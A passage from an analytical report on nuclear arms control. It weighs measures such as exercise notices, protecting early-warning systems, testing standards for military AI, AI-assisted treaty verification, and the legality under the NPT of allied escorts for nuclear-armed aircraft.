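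Suppose a warning model wrongly flags 2 per cent of 10,000 ordinary formations a year, producing 200 false alarms. If 150 of them match notices of exercises, officers have 50 left to investigate. But an attacker can announce an exercise and then attack under cover of it, so officers could never treat a notice as proof of harmless intent. A notice can still help when aircraft do something it did not mention.

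#### Sensors and warning systems

A country could separate its nuclear sensors from its conventional ones without an agreement with other countries. The United States plans a similar separation for some of its communications satellites, replacing those that carry both nuclear and ordinary military traffic with separate satellites for each. An enemy could then attack the conventional system without affecting the nuclear one. However, an enemy planning a nuclear strike would also know which satellites to attack first, and separate systems cost more. Outsiders could see both sets of satellites being launched but could not confirm that the conventional set carried no nuclear traffic.

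A promise not to attack nuclear warning systems would allow the sharing to continue but put the shared sensors off limits. Because the promise restricts conduct, it avoids Lin's objection, and software could help countries keep it. Reviewers can overlook dual-purpose sites on a long target list, as the earlier example showed. If the owner had declared the sites' coordinates, a simple program could remove them from every list. The large early-warning radars are fixed and well known, so declaring them would reveal little. This approach would not work for mobile command posts, because no government would publish their locations.

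Under this rule, Russia or China would give up the chance to attack American warning satellites, which also help to defend conventional forces against missiles. The United States would give up the chance to attack Chinese air-defence radars that also serve nuclear warning. Each side might therefore accuse the other of giving useful military equipment a nuclear role to protect it from attack.

In May 2024, Ukrainian drones reportedly damaged a Russian early-warning radar near Armavir. A promise among the United States, Russia and China not to attack such radars would not have bound Ukraine, which had its own reasons to attack. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so a single attack of this kind need not lead to nuclear use.

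A 1971 agreement covers part of the problem. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. This gives a government a reason to ask about interference before concluding that it is under attack. Extending the agreement to China and to cyberattacks would require little of the parties and no verification, because a country that is unsure what has happened benefits from notifying the others.

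#### Testing standards

In engineering, "verification" also means checking that a system does what it should. Fishberg argues that leaders need guarantees about the worst case in nuclear command, not just good average performance. Researchers can now prove such guarantees for certain kinds of AI. They might prove, for example, that a planner never schedules a tanker to give away more fuel than it carries. Nobody can prove in the same way that a detector will recognise every launcher, because no equation defines what a launcher looks like in a photograph.

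An agreement could still require tests on unfamiliar data, a measured false alarm rate, and a record of who approved the results. The United States took a milder approach under President Joe Biden with a political declaration on responsible military AI. Lin points out that the declaration left each government to decide what words such as "appropriate" and "auditable" meant. Sharing test results would be more convincing, but it would also show an enemy which tricks work.

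Testing standards mainly protect a country from its own mistakes, so governments have a reason to follow them even if their rivals do not. The standards do not reassure an opponent who fears that the software works, because a thoroughly tested system for hunting submarines is more threatening than a bad one.

Notice of exercises and the extension of the 1971 agreement look the most achievable of the six measures, because a country loses little if the others cheat. A promise not to attack fixed warning radars and satellites would be more valuable but harder to get. Sanctuaries and limits on trailing would address the fear of losing missile submarines most directly, but they would require the most from the United States and are the hardest to verify.

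### If retaliatory forces can no longer hide

In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), the former arms control negotiator Rose Gottemoeller considers what nuclear powers could do once they can no longer count on their second-strike forces surviving a first strike. Broadly, a government in that position can try to hide its forces better, build more of them, plan to launch sooner, or negotiate restraint.

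Building more launchers quickly becomes expensive. A country that wants ten to survive on average needs 100 if an attacker can destroy 90 per cent of them, 200 if it can destroy 95 per cent, and 1,000 if it can destroy 99 per cent. Since New START expired, no treaty stops the United States or Russia from building more. Launching sooner is cheaper but raises the risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Hiding launchers better is the least provocative choice, and it may be enough for a large country with good decoys and many roads.

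Negotiated restraint is attractive if both sides' forces are becoming vulnerable at about the same rate, because each then has something to offer. If one government is ahead in tracking, it may prefer to keep its lead, and the other can offer only limits on its nuclear arsenal in return. Such a trade would be hard to value, because nobody knows how many warheads a promise not to improve a sonar network is worth.

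The Arms Control Association proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers freeze the size of their nuclear forces as a first step. A freeze would be simpler to verify than any limit on tracking launchers. But it could also make tracking more worrying, because a country whose launchers became easier to find could not respond by building more.

### Better monitoring and better spying

The image analysis that threatens mobile launchers could also help verify treaties. A model could compare photographs of every declared missile base each week and alert an analyst to a new shelter or an extra vehicle. The 2025 UN General Assembly resolution encourages research on AI for verifying nuclear disarmament.

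Checking compliance with a treaty is in some ways easier than finding targets to attack. Suppose a model examines 100 declared bases once a week and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. An analyst can check that one false report a week against another photograph. The same error rate produced about 10,000 false reports in the earlier example of a search through a million vehicles. A treaty inspector can also wait days for an answer, while an attacker needs it in minutes. Finding undeclared bases would still require a wide search, which would produce many more false reports.

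In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), the political scientist Jane Vaynman explains why such improvements may not lead to more agreements. Countries accept monitoring when it can reveal cheating without revealing too much that would help an enemy. A new technology often reveals more of both. Photographs that prove a country has no more than 100 launchers may also help an attacker by showing which gates the launchers use, how often they leave and which shelters stand empty.

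Negotiators could try to make the data good enough for counting but too poor for targeting. They could delay its release. A week-old photograph can show how many launchers were in a garrison, but a launcher that has since driven away could be almost anywhere in its patrol area. They could also limit the quality of the images. The Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, capped the resolution of ordinary photographs at 30 centimetres. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

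Such limits have lost some of their value because companies now sell satellite pictures at least that sharp. A state worried about spying cannot prevent foreign observation by refusing a treaty, so agreeing to share similar pictures is less risky than it once was. On-site inspections and data from inside a base remain far more sensitive. Vaynman's trade-off is therefore strongest where outside observation cannot verify compliance, which includes nearly everything to do with software.

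### Whether allies may lawfully help

The support flights in NATO's nuclear exercises raise the separate question of whether countries that have renounced nuclear weapons may help deliver another country's. Article I of the NPT forbids nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. Article II forbids other members to receive either. Both articles cover direct and indirect transfers.

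NATO governments argue that no transfer takes place in peacetime because American personnel keep custody of the bombs. American officials said in 1967 that the treaty would no longer apply once a decision had been made to go to war. They had shown this interpretation to Soviet negotiators, who, by the American account, did not object. William Alberque, a former NATO official, traced this history in a 2017 study for Ifri and concluded that Moscow had accepted the arrangements.

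Critics, including China and many non-aligned states, reply that an understanding between two superpowers cannot change what the other members agreed to. They object especially to the wartime exception, because war is when control over a bomb matters. Russia made similar complaints for years but weakened its case in 2023, when it announced that it was placing nuclear weapons in Belarus and cited NATO's practice as precedent.

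The argument about nuclear bombs carried by allied fighters does not fully apply to escorts and tankers. A Polish F-16 that escorts a nuclear-armed aircraft never carries the weapon, and its pilot cannot release it. The treaty forbids nuclear powers to help others acquire nuclear weapons, but it does not ban helping a nuclear power use its own. On the text alone, supporters have a better case than critics on conventional escorts, and a stronger case than they have on dual-capable aircraft. Critics can still argue that the flights make nuclear weapons more useful and so undermine the treaty's commitment to disarmament. This political objection is serious, but it is harder to tie to a specific breach.

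The 2026 NPT review conference did not settle the dispute over nuclear sharing. Flatoff and Kimball report that several states criticised the stationing of American weapons in allied countries and possible new sharing arrangements, while Western European governments defended their policies as compatible with the letter of the treaty. According to the United Nations, wording that expressed concern about new arrangements was removed from the draft. International inspectors cannot resolve the dispute, because their mandate under the NPT is to account for nuclear material and does not extend to examining what a tanker squadron trains for.

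The treaty banning nuclear weapons is much clearer. It forbids its members to assist anyone, in any way, with activities it prohibits, including the use of nuclear weapons, so a member could hardly provide escorts for a nuclear strike. No NATO country has joined it. Sweden voted for its adoption in 2017 but never signed, and in November 2026 Swedish Gripen fighters trained with aircraft from France's nuclear force.
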